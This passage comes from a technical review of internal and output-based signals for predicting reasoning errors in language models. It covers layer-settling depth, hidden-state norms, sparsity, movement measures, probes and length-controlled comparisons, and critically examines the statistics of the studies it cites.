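| GPT-OSS-120B medium, HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B medium, GPQA Diamond | 73.8% | 73.3% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
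| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA Diamond | 67.8% | 68.2% | 68.2% | 69.7% |

Think@n used 48 to 50 per cent fewer tokens than the vote over all responses. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, it used about 155,000 tokens per problem instead of 308,000. These counts don't include the computation needed to project every layer onto the vocabulary, which should be small for 50 tokens per response.

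Think@n was on average 1.5 points more accurate than the ordinary vote, but a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The ordinary vote's score also varies in the published results. Chen and colleagues report 92.7 per cent on AIME 2025 in their main comparison but 90.0 per cent in another, using the same number of tokens. It is safer to conclude that Think@n matched the ordinary vote with half the tokens.

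Stopping half the responses after 50 tokens would save about the same amount of compute whichever half was stopped. A vote over 24 randomly chosen responses would show how much the ratio contributes, but Chen and colleagues do not report one. The self-certainty column is a partial check, because that method also keeps half the responses and uses nearly the same compute. Think@n did better than self-certainty in seven of the eight comparisons.

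It is unclear why the first 50 tokens would be enough. GPT-OSS-120B's responses on AIME 2025 averaged about 6,400 tokens, and the two example responses begin by restating the geometry problem. With 50 tokens, the ratio can also change only in steps of two percentage points. Even so, Think@n reached 94.7 per cent with a 50-token prefix, 92.0 to 92.7 per cent with prefixes of 100 to 2,000 tokens, and 94.0 per cent with the complete responses. These differences amount to less than one problem, so they do not show that a short prefix is better. The scores do suggest that the selection works without detecting any particular mistake in the later reasoning.

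### What a projected layer can hide

All these measures have the weaknesses of the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically gives some tokens too much probability until the very end of the network, so a token could appear to settle late even if the information was present earlier. Chen and colleagues' printed formula also omits the final normalization, which Yauw and colleagues apply at every layer.

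The tuned lens corrects part of the mismatch but creates another problem for measuring depth. It is trained to predict the final output from each layer, so it may show what later layers usually do with a hidden state instead of what the model has already computed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this as a limitation and cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the plain projection does. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that a layer can contain information that later layers use even if no matching token ranks near the top.

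Yauw and colleagues applied their stricter measure of settling to three distilled DeepSeek models. They concluded that too many tokens settle late for the measure to identify important reasoning steps by itself, so they combined it with a score that identifies tokens whose hidden states are strongly related to the correct answer. Between 63 and 94 per cent of these tokens settled late in the combinations of model and task that had enough of them to compare. This is informative only if late settling is less common among tokens in general. A monitor also could not compute the score, because it would not have the correct answer.

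### Early settling in right and wrong answers

Early settling can accompany a wrong answer even when low entropy usually accompanies a right one, because entropy describes the last layer's distribution, while settling depth is the layer at which the prediction stops changing. In the ten-layer example, "and" and "13" both end with zero entropy, although "and" settles at layer 3 and "13" at layer 9.

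Chen and colleagues cite research in which early layers favour common, generic tokens and later layers revise these predictions to fit the context. If the later layers don't correct a familiar but wrong guess, the prediction will settle early and the final entropy may be low. In a difficult calculation, the prediction can settle late and still end with near certainty. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the more accurate responses had, on average, both lower entropy and a larger share of tokens whose predictions settled late.

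Some predictions settle early because they are easy. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories and asked how two people were related, which required combining between two and ten relationships. In several of the larger models, the correct answer began to emerge a few layers earlier for the easier stories, while most smaller models showed little difference. Early settling should therefore sometimes be a good sign when a monitor compares answers to different questions.

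Lioubashevski and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL's predictions on ordinary text. When the model's top prediction was wrong, its second choice was right 32 per cent of the time if that choice had stopped changing at least seven layers before the end, but only 17 per cent of the time if it kept changing until the last layer.

Changes in late layers can also remove a correct answer. On Curth and colleagues' hardest stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first up to 50 per cent of the time at intermediate layers, but only 10 per cent of the time at the last layer. The prompt did not use the format that this model expects, which may explain part of the drop. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) looks for a similar reversal in character-counting tasks by tracing where in the network the model suppresses the correct answer.

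In Curth and colleagues' experiment, family relationships became readable about two-thirds of the way through the network. Entropy then fell but rose again in the final layers, perhaps because these layers reduce overconfidence. Final entropy can therefore be high even when an intermediate layer's prediction was much more certain.

The deep-thinking ratio might be most useful as a supplement to entropy when a model repeats itself. If predictions of copied tokens settle in early layers, as they did for "13" after its first appearance, a loop should have a low ratio as well as near-zero entropy. The trace would look confident by its entropy, but the low ratio would be evidence against it. Chen and colleagues did not test the ratio on loops.

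## The size, concentration and movement of hidden states

Settling depth relies on the logit lens, which can decode an early layer incorrectly. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the hidden states without projecting them onto the vocabulary. They can measure the length of each hidden state vector, how evenly its values contribute to that length, and how far it moves between tokens or layers. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns in a hidden state accompany failure. These methods need access to the model's internal values, so outsiders can use them only on open-weight models.

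### The length of the vector

The length, or $\ell_2$ norm, of a hidden state is the square root of the sum of its squared values:

$$\|h\|_2 = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_d^2}$$

The norm of a hidden state is its length as a vector. For example, a vector with the values 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes the norm as a sign of how intensely a model is reasoning. In Qwen3 models, the norm stayed fairly low in the early and middle layers and rose sharply over about the last quarter of the network. It was also higher when a model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

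To link the norm to reasoning, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer. They then selected the learned directions, or features, that were most active in written-out reasoning compared with direct answers, and called them reasoning features. Their proof that the norm reflects the activity of these features makes four assumptions:

1. The features have length 1 and are almost perpendicular to one another.
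2. The autoencoder reconstructs each hidden state almost exactly.
3. The average hidden state during reasoning has a base part, which direct answers share, and a reasoning part that is almost perpendicular to it.
4. The features divide cleanly into those for the base part and those for the reasoning part.

Suppose the base part has length 40 and the reasoning part has length 30. If they are perpendicular, the total length is 50 by Pythagoras' theorem, and the length of the reasoning part can be recovered as $\sqrt{50^2 - 40^2} = 30$. The theorem generalizes this. The total increase in reasoning-feature activity equals the following expression, up to constant factors and a small error:

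$$\sqrt{\|\bar{h}_{\text{think}}\|_2^2 - \|\bar{h}_{\text{non}}\|_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{think}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{non}}$ are the average hidden states with and without written-out reasoning.

The third assumption matters a great deal. If the two parts in the example met at 120 degrees, the total length would be about 36, so the vector would become shorter as the reasoning features became more active. Zhang and colleagues report measurements that roughly support all four assumptions, but the theorem only compares reasoning with direct answering and does not show whether the reasoning is right.

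Across the layers of four models, the norm of the hidden state had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with reasoning-feature activity. Depth could explain much of this. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so its norm usually grows through the network and will correlate with anything else that rises in later layers. Comparing tokens within a single layer would be a stricter test.

The norm in the last quarter of layers also had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.67 with output entropy. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' explanation that important tokens need larger norms to separate their logits more sharply. Sharper separation would lower entropy, and the final normalization removes the vector's overall length anyway. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied may explain the correlation instead, because they raise both the norm and the entropy. Repeating the measurement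 without those neurons would show how much they contribute.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether high-norm states matter by shrinking them to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of layers. Accuracy fell much more than when they shrank the same share of randomly chosen states. But the next layer normalizes its input, so its update is still roughly the usual size. If a state has length 100 and the update has length 10, shrinking the state makes the two equally long. The experiment shows that the model depends on what it computed at those positions, but not that a naturally smaller norm leads to mistakes.

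They also used the norm to improve answers in three ways. When the norm peaked, one method ran the same layer again, and another added a similar high-norm state from earlier in the trace. A third method generated several responses and chose the one with the highest total norm:

$$S = \sum_{t}\sum_{\ell = L/3}^{L} \|h_{\ell,t}\|_2$$

The average gain was 4.51 per cent, and 9.13 per cent on difficult tasks such as AIME. These are relative gains, so a 9.13 per cent gain would raise an accuracy of 50 per cent to about 54.6 per cent.

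The third method is the closest to an error detector, but its score adds up the norms of all tokens, so it grows with response length, as EDIS does. Choosing the longest response would be a useful control. Length may also explain why AIME and GPQA responses have larger total norms than responses to easier benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues write that the norm measures "internal deliberation intensity rather than absolute factual correctness". Their experiments support using it as a rough measure of effort but do not establish that it predicts errors.

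### Concentration in a few dimensions

Two hidden states of the same length can distribute it differently. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, a NeurIPS 2026 paper, measure this with Top-k Energy. It is the share of the squared length that comes from the largest $k$ per cent of the values, ignoring their signs:

$$\text{Top-}k\text{ Energy} = \frac{1}{\|h\|_2^2}\sum_{i \in A} h_i^2$$

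Here $A$ is the set of positions that hold those largest values. For the vector (3, −1, 1, 1), the squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1. The largest 25 per cent of the values is just the 3, so Top-25% Energy is 9/12, or 0.75. For (2, 2, 2, 2) it is 0.25, the lowest possible value. Doubling every value in a vector leaves the result unchanged, so Top-k Energy is independent of the norm.

Jin and colleagues call a concentrated vector "sparse", although its smaller values need not be zero. They measure this concentration in the last layer at the last token of the prompt, where massive activations are unlikely to dominate the result.

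The hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B became more concentrated from the easiest to the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500. The correlation with difficulty was above 0.89 in magnitude for Top-10% Energy and two other measures of sparsity. In other experiments, concentration increased when the researchers added wrong options to multiple-choice questions, supplied a text that contradicted what the model had learned, or lengthened the context from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Two of these changes made the prompt longer, so difficulty was not the only thing that varied.

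Jin and colleagues describe the effect as noisy on individual examples and clear only across a dataset, so the high correlation does not show that the measure can grade a single question. They also tested 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, a larger collection with finer difficulty scores, and report p-values below $10^{-119}$. With that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23, which would explain only about 5 per cent of the variation, would be enough to produce such a p-value.

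The measurement also comes too early to detect a mistake in a reasoning trace. Jin and colleagues asked the model to answer without writing out its reasoning, and recorded the hidden state before the model wrote anything. They report that the patterns are noticeably less stable when the model writes out its reasoning. Top-k Energy might therefore help estimate how hard a set of questions is for a model, but the evidence gives little reason to use it to monitor the model's reasoning as it happens.

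To investigate the cause, Jin and colleagues trained a small transformer on facts from an artificial network of entities. Its hidden states first became more concentrated. They then spread out again for material the model had mastered, but stayed relatively concentrated for unfamiliar combinations. Concentration may therefore reflect how unfamiliar a question is to the model. Jin and colleagues used concentration to choose worked examples that matched a question's difficulty, a method that outperformed standard prompting on MATH-500. This method needs only an estimate of difficulty, not a prediction of which answers are wrong.

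### Movement across tokens and layers

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure how hidden states change while a model writes. For token $t$ and layer $\ell$, they calculate two distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell] = \|h_t^\ell - h_{t-1}^\ell\|_2 \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,\ell] = \|h_t^\ell - h_t^{\ell-1}\|_2$$

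The first compares neighbouring tokens at one layer, and the second compares neighbouring layers at one token. Their score, StALT, averages the distances between tokens, with more weight on the layers that change the current hidden state most:

$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_{t,\ell}\,\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell]$$

The weights $w_{t,\ell}$ are the softmax of the layer distances. Layer distances of 1, 2 and 3 give weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the token distances at those layers are 4, 5 and 10, the weighted average is 8.2, compared with a plain average of 6.3.

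The softmax can saturate: if one layer's distance exceeds all the others by 10, that layer receives more than 99 per cent of the weight, and the score depends almost entirely on movement at that layer. The distances also grow with the norm of the hidden states. Two perpendicular vectors of length 10 are 14.1 apart, while two of length 20 are 28.3 apart. Dividing each distance by the length of the vectors would help separate movement from size.

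Furuya and Tanimura first compared correct and incorrect traces from Qwen3-0.6B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems and the general questions of MMLU-Pro. Both distances tended to be larger in correct traces, mainly near the end. On MMLU-Pro, the gap was widest in subjects such as mathematics and physics, and much smaller in history and law. Llama 3.1 8B, the non-reasoning model, showed little difference between correct and incorrect traces.

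When StALT was tested on five reasoning models, the gap between correct and incorrect traces was largest on GSM8K and MATH-500 and smaller on GPQA Diamond. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model without this kind of reasoning training, had no consistent gap.

The differences appeared mainly near the end of the trace, when the model may already be stating its answer, so they are less useful as an early warning. If some incorrect traces ended before reaching an answer, the comparison also mixed finished responses with unfinished ones.

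Furuya and Tanimura controlled for response length, which many studies of this kind do not. Token count alone was a competitive predictor of correctness, so they grouped Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 responses by length and found that StALT still predicted correctness within the groups. This test covers one model and one benchmark, with fairly coarse groups, but it is better evidence than a comparison of responses of all lengths.

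### Reasoning energy within a step

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, measure change within a whole reasoning step. At each layer, they calculate how similar the hidden states of the step's tokens are to one another. They then compare this pattern of similarities with the pattern at the next layer, using a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). The reasoning energy of step $t$ is:

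$$E_t = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\left[1 - \text{CKA}\!\left(G_t^{(\ell)}, G_t^{(\ell+1)}\right)\right]$$

Here $G_t^{(\ell)}$ is the table of similarities at layer $\ell$, after centring.

Suppose a step has three tokens and each hidden state is a single number. At one layer the numbers are 1, 1 and −2, so the first two tokens are alike. At the next they are 2, −1 and −1, so the last two are alike. The CKA is 9/36, or 0.25, and this pair of layers adds 0.75 to the energy. If the numbers had doubled to 2, 2 and −4 instead, the CKA would be 1 and the pair would add nothing. Changes in overall size therefore don't affect reasoning energy, though they do affect StALT. Reasoning energy also depends on relationships between tokens, whereas the deep-thinking ratio treats each token separately.

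The study tested Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 3 4B on six sets of mathematics, common-sense and multi-step factual questions. Incorrect traces had lower energy than correct ones in some kinds of step, especially final checks and conclusions. In other steps, the two groups often overlapped. Energy ranged from about 2 to 7 in Llama and 10 to 27.5 in Gemma, so a threshold for one model would not work for another.

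Wei and colleagues trained a logistic regression on labelled traces to detect wrong answers. Its inputs were the token count and 12 features of the energy and the sequence of steps. They compared this classifier with token count alone and with four scores based on token probabilities: mean log-probability, entropy, perplexity and self-certainty. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, all four probability-based scores had an F1 of 0 for every model, while the classifier reached 0.46 to 0.53. Wei and colleagues attribute the zeros to a fundamental limitation of output confidence on such questions, not an implementation error.

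That explanation is doubtful, because the PR-AUC of the four scores is also listed as 0.000. Between 30 and 41 per cent of the answers were wrong. At 30 per cent, even a score that ranked every wrong answer last would have a PR-AUC of about 0.17. Missing scores or a calculation error seem more likely.

The other comparisons with these scores may also be unfair. For Llama, all four scores did worse than guessing on each of the five remaining benchmarks, with a PR-AUC below the share of wrong answers. That could happen if high confidence was counted as a sign of error.

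F1 is also a weak basis for comparison here, because a detector that flags every answer can score well. If a share $p$ of the answers is wrong, that detector's F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. Phi-4-mini gets 95 per cent of its answers wrong on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step factual questions, so flagging everything scores 0.974, the same as the energy classifier. Flagging everything comes within 0.02 of the classifier's F1 in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other two, the classifier does better for Gemma on MATH and worse for Llama on StrategyQA.

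PR-AUC is more informative because it measures how well the score ranks answers. The table gives results for five of the 18 combinations.

| Model and benchmark | Guessing level | Energy classifier | Token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 0.449 | 0.644 | 0.395 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MATH | 0.509 | 0.838 | 0.779 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 0.348 | 0.479 | 0.420 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HotpotQA | 0.829 | 0.861 | 0.869 |
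| Phi-4-mini, StrategyQA | 0.354 | 0.367 | 0.347 |

Phi-4-mini's GSM8K result suggests that energy can contain useful information beyond length. For Gemma, token count alone gives most of the improvement over guessing. Each test set has only about 140 to 160 traces, so small differences are unreliable.

### Predicting whether a trace will conclude

The norm, Top-k Energy, StALT and reasoning energy can be computed without labelled data, although setting an alarm threshold requires examples of failure. A probe must first be trained on labelled examples.

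In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) trained probes to predict whether a trace would reach a conclusion. The "saturation" in the title refers to accuracy that stops rising as the model gets more tokens, not to activations.

They ran the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 AIME problems, with greedy decoding and a limit of 10,000 tokens. In the run they used for the probes, about 124 traces reached the end of their reasoning and 76 did not. Of the traces that reached the end, 90.3 per cent were correct, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, so predicting the outcome early would be valuable.

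The probes were logistic regressions on a single hidden state. At token 150, the best of the 28 layers gave an AUROC of 0.608, with a standard deviation of 0.080 across five test folds. In a separate test of nine positions between tokens 50 and 300, probes at a middle layer had AUROCs of 0.561 to 0.615, compared with 0.533 to 0.595 for classifiers that used entropy, repetition and token count. The probes did better at eight of the nine positions, by 0.035 on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

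Oladri and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, which makes weak results look slightly better. If they did this after averaging the five folds, a useless probe would be expected to score about 0.53 with this many traces. Choosing the best of 28 layers raises the expected score further, so 0.608 is weak evidence even before considering the uncertainty between folds.

Problem difficulty predicts failure at least as well as the probes do. AIME problems generally become harder from number 1 to number 15. In an earlier run on the same 200 problems, 41 of the 87 traces that failed to conclude were for problems 11 to 15, compared with 18 of the 113 that concluded. Flagging every problem in that range would give an AUROC of about 0.66 without using hidden states or reasoning tokens. The comparison is approximate because the probes used the second run, but they could mainly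 be detecting that a question is hard.

The difference between the runs also suggests a limit on how well any early probe could predict outcomes. Both runs used greedy decoding on the same problems, yet the share of traces that concluded rose from 56.5 to 62 per cent. Small numerical differences may have changed the outcome of some traces, in which case those outcomes were not settled early on.

### Neurons that differ between right and wrong traces

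Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, controlled for differences between problems more carefully. They had Qwen3-32B write eight solutions to each problem and kept only problems with four right and four wrong solutions, so a probe could not succeed simply by recognizing the hard problems. This left 120 traces from 15 AIME problems and 104 traces from 13 AMC-12 problems.

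They then ran two smaller Qwen3 models over the traces and trained probes on the neuron activations at the last token before the final answer.

| Model that read the traces | AUROC on AIME | AUROC on AMC-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.764 | 0.709 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.715 | 0.673 |

Dong and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With 60 right and 60 wrong traces, the standard error would be roughly 0.05 if the traces were independent, but it is probably larger because each problem has eight traces.

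The random split between training and test data could put different solutions to the same problem in both sets, and the last hidden state may already contain the answer the trace is about to give. A probe could therefore learn that 204 is the right answer to a particular problem without learning anything about good reasoning. Testing it on new problems would rule this out. The probes also do not measure the reasoning of the model whose hidden states they read, since a larger model wrote the traces.

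Dong and colleagues conclude that a small subset of neurons predicts correctness, but they gave each probe 131,072 activations, which is more than three quarters of the neurons they considered in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They select the "reasoning-critical" neurons separately, by comparing each neuron's average activation over right and wrong traces. They keep only neurons whose average is positive for one kind of trace and negative for the other, then take the 50 with the largest difference. This rule excludes a neuron that averages 5 in right traces and 2 in wrong ones but allows one that averages 0.2 and −0.1.

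Pushing these neurons towards their values in correct traces raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 47.8 to 60.9 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 40.9 to 54.5 per cent on AIME 2025. Some problems were used to identify the neurons, which left only 23 and 22 for testing, so each gain is three more correct answers. Steering random neurons lowered accuracy, which suggests that the choice of neurons mattered. The scores do not show whether an activation could have been used to predict a particular mistake.

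The steered traces also took a more direct path through the layers. This can be consistent with Furuya and Tanimura's finding of greater movement in correct traces, because Dong and colleagues divide the total distance travelled between layers by the distance between the first and last hidden states. A hidden state that moves 10 units in the same direction at every layer travels far, but in a straight line. Correct reasoning could therefore involve larger changes between layers and a straighter path.

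### A monitor for degrading agents

Agents, which are models that carry out a task over several steps, can also loop, drift from the task or get stuck. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, built a monitor that runs alongside the agent to detect these problems. One version periodically asks the model itself to assess the latest steps, which added about 11 per cent to the running time. The other uses a probe on hidden states the model has already computed, averaged over the last ten tokens of a step. It added no measurable running time.

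The best of four probes, each on a different layer of Gemma 4 E4B, had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.840, and the other three scored 0.72 to 0.78. There were 35 examples, of which only ten showed degradation. All four probes separated the training examples perfectly, which is easy when each example has 2,560 values. If the examples were independent, the standard error of the best result would be about 0.08, but several came from successive steps of the same task. The probe could have learned to recognize particular tasks instead of degradation.

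The labels are also uncertain because the same model produced them by judging its own steps. At best, the AUROC measures how well the probe reproduces those judgements, which human annotators might not share. When Khan and Khan collected data again, only three of the 32 examples showed degradation, too few for a valid AUROC.

They then used the probe to decide when to add guidance to the agent's prompt. The model's ratings of its own work improved by an average of 0.47 standard deviations over six tasks, but most of the gain came from one discussion of the liar paradox. Without that task, the average was about 0.16. In some runs, the monitor never intervened and the ratings still matched or exceeded those from runs without it, so random variation or biased self-assessment could explain at least part of the gain. Khan and Khan describe the work as a feasibility study.

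### Failing reasoning or a hard question

Dong and colleagues' steering method includes a second classifier that determines when to intervene. This classifier uses only activations from the prompt, before the model writes any reasoning, and it predicts failure on AIME problems with an AUROC of 0.835. That is higher than any of their results from completed traces, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

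A classifier given only the prompt can estimate how likely the model is to fail on that question, but it cannot detect a mistake in a trace that does not yet exist. If ten attempts at one question produce five right and five wrong answers, it gives all ten the same score. Hidden states from the middle of a trace may contain the same information about the question, so a probe's good AUROC over many questions does not show that it has detected failing reasoning.

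As with early entropy, separating difficulty from failure requires comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question. Dong and colleagues' balanced traces allow this comparison, but their random split may put the same question in both the training and the test data. Oladri and colleagues used only one trace per problem, so their results can't separate the two.

Hidden states can contain information about individual steps that is hard to find in the text. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, trained probes to identify the steps a model needs to reach the right answer. They tested five reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. They labelled steps by removing them and checking whether the model could still answer correctly.

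The probes classified each step before the model wrote the next one, and were correct at least 80 per cent of the time on balanced data, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the text, reached at most 60 per cent. When Nikankin and colleagues computed each step's hidden states without the preceding text, the probes' accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, so the probes had been using information from the earlier reasoning as well as the step's wording.

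Nikankin and colleagues included only traces with correct answers, so these probes do not detect errors. In a failed trace, a faulty step might look important because the later reasoning depends on it.

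## How well the signals predict errors

Most of the detection results so far come from small or medium-sized models on mathematics benchmarks, and few of the studies checked whether their score measures more than the length of the trace. A dependable score should separate right from wrong answers among traces of equal length, change little when irrelevant padding is added, and keep working on other tasks and models. Even then, it is useful only if enough of its warnings are correct, which depends on how often the model is wrong.

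### Length as a detector

Wrong answers usually come with longer traces. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. Token count alone can therefore be used to detect errors, and any score that grows with length will partly reflect token count.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how well response length predicts errors. Six open-weight models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 families answered 1,171 problems eight times each. The two Qwen models did this both with and without reasoning mode, giving eight configurations and 74,944 responses in total. On MATH-500, rating shorter responses as more likely to be right gave an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929. The best values for EDIS and uncertainty trace profiles were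 just above 0.80, but they were measured on other models and partly on other problems.

Some of these errors are easy to detect by length. With reasoning on, about a tenth of Qwen3-8B's errors on MATH-500 and more than a quarter of its errors on AIME were responses with no answer that the grading program could extract. Most of these probably reached the 32,768-token limit, so they would be among the longest responses.

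Problem difficulty probably matters more. As with early entropy and probes, length may mainly separate hard problems from easy ones.

Althoubi also tested whether a count of hedging expressions, such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", contains anything beyond length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the count alone had an AUROC of 0.807. Althoubi then ranked the responses by hedging and by length, predicted each hedging rank from the length rank, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted ranks. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the count by length was a milder correction, which lowered the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.611. (Althoubi does not explain why the two starting values differ.)

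The same correction lowered Gemma 3 12B's AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148, which is far enough below 0.5 to make the score a strong predictor in the opposite direction. This probably happened because the model seldom hedges. If most responses contain no hedging words, their counts tie, and subtracting a prediction based on length ranks them by length. The corrected score is then mostly length with its sign reversed. Correcting for length can therefore reintroduce its effect, though this problem should be much smaller for Qwen3-8B, whose traces are long enough for the number of hedging words to vary widely.

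The result for Qwen weakens the evidence from Ding and colleagues, who found twice as many thinking tokens in wrong responses as in correct ones but did not adjust for length. *SELFDOUBT* proposes a "Hedge-to-Verify Ratio", which compares expressions of doubt with explicit checks. Both should become more common as a trace grows, so the ratio might depend less on length than either count does.

### Whether reasoning training makes length informative

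In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) treat the length of a reasoning trace as a useful confidence score. They report that length still predicted correctness after they adjusted for problem difficulty and for a length bias in the GRPO training algorithm. They also claim in the abstract that reasoning training "fundamentally alters" the relationship between length and accuracy.

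Althoubi reports their AUROC as 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and adds that they found counting a few common high-entropy tokens worked about as well as counting all tokens. This result adds to the doubts about EDIS.

Althoubi's results do not show this effect of training. On MATH-500, the average AUROC of length was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without it. The highest value came from Gemma 3 27B, which Althoubi describes as having no reasoning training. Althoubi had predicted the opposite in writing before the analysis, so the result is unlikely to come from searching for a preferred answer.

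Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. Response length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Devic and colleagues used knowledge and multiple-choice benchmarks, where response length varies less. Their AUROCs all fall within Althoubi's range for multiple choice.

This explains why Althoubi's figures are higher, but not why Devic and colleagues found a difference between reasoning and base models. Two of Althoubi's four configurations without reasoning are Qwen models with reasoning mode switched off, which doesn't change their reasoning-trained weights. The other two are Gemma models that Google tuned to follow instructions, so none of the four is a base model. Length can apparently predict errors in mathematics without reasoning training, but such training could still strengthen the relationship on other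 tasks.

### Comparing responses of similar length

Braun and colleagues tested which scores still predict errors after controlling for response length. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH, SuperGPQA and the trivia set TriviaQA. For each model and benchmark, the researchers sorted the responses into ten groups by token count, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results.

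| Score | AUROC, all responses | Change within length groups |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.686 | −0.162 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | −0.094 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.677 | −0.050 |
| Self-certainty | 0.669 | −0.044 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.678 | −0.018 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | −0.015 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | −0.018 |

TokUR recalculates token probabilities after small random changes to the model's weights and adds up the resulting uncertainty over all tokens. U-Lens, Braun and colleagues' own score, combines token entropy with a measurement of the hidden state.

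Correcting for trace length lowers the AUROC of mean token entropy very little, to about 0.66, so mean entropy contains information that length does not. The AUROC drops more for the sum in TokUR and for maximum entropy, as expected, since both tend to grow with trace length.

The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. Self-certainty's score fell from 0.678 to 0.561 for Gemma 4 but only from 0.722 to 0.691 for Qwen3.5. For Magistral, mean entropy's score improved slightly within the length groups, from 0.608 to 0.626.

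Two responses in the same group can still answer very different questions, so this method does not fully control for difficulty. Correcting for length can also remove useful information. If a model writes more because its reasoning is failing, length is a sign of failure, and someone who only wants to find errors has no reason to ignore it. The correction shows how much a score adds to a token count, which requires no extra computation.

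### Uncertainty in the reasoning and in the final text

Reasoning models usually mark where their reasoning ends and the text for the user begins. *Know What You Know* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty in these two parts. Two Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 1,000 problems eight times each. The paper's "entropy" is the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, which is related to token entropy but depends only on the selected tokens.

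| Model | AUROC, reasoning part | AUROC, final text |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.745 | 0.778 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.700 | 0.738 |

The final text was the better predictor for both models, though by less than 0.04. Zhao, Yang and colleagues argue that length does not explain this. In their scatter plots, uncertainty in the final text was not strongly related to the text's length, and wrong responses tended to be more uncertain than right ones of similar length.

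These plots are useful but incomplete, because they show the length of the final text and not of the reasoning before it. A model may reason for 12,000 tokens and then write a short, uncertain answer, so the score could still be related to the length of the whole response. Calculating the AUROC within groups of responses of similar total length would test this, but the study doesn't report this.

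In Althoubi's results, the entropy of answer tokens predicted errors much less well. On MATH-500, the AUROC was 0.586 to 0.618 for the Qwen configurations and 0.389 to 0.478 for Olmo and Gemma, where wrong answers tended to have lower entropy. The two studies may have measured different stretches of text. A final text often repeats the main steps of the solution, while the answer may be only a few tokens long. By the time the model writes an answer such as "204", it has often already stated that result in its reasoning, so low entropy there may only mean that it is copying.

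### Lengthening a trace without changing the answer

Comparisons between existing responses cannot show what length itself does to a score, because longer responses also differ in content. Braun and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they changed only the length:

1. Gemma 4 answered a short factual question, such as the colour of snow, with an empty reasoning section.
2. The researchers filled the reasoning section with a counting sequence (1, 2, 3 and so on) and placed the same answer after it.
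3. They repeated this at 100 lengths, including one sequence that counted to 20,000.
4. At every length, they checked that the model would still have chosen the same answer.

Across 24 questions, scores that add up uncertainty over tokens, including TokUR and the summed negative log-probability, rose as the sequence grew. The response looked more certain by averaged scores, namely mean token entropy, mean negative log-probability and self-certainty. The probability of the first token stayed nearly constant.

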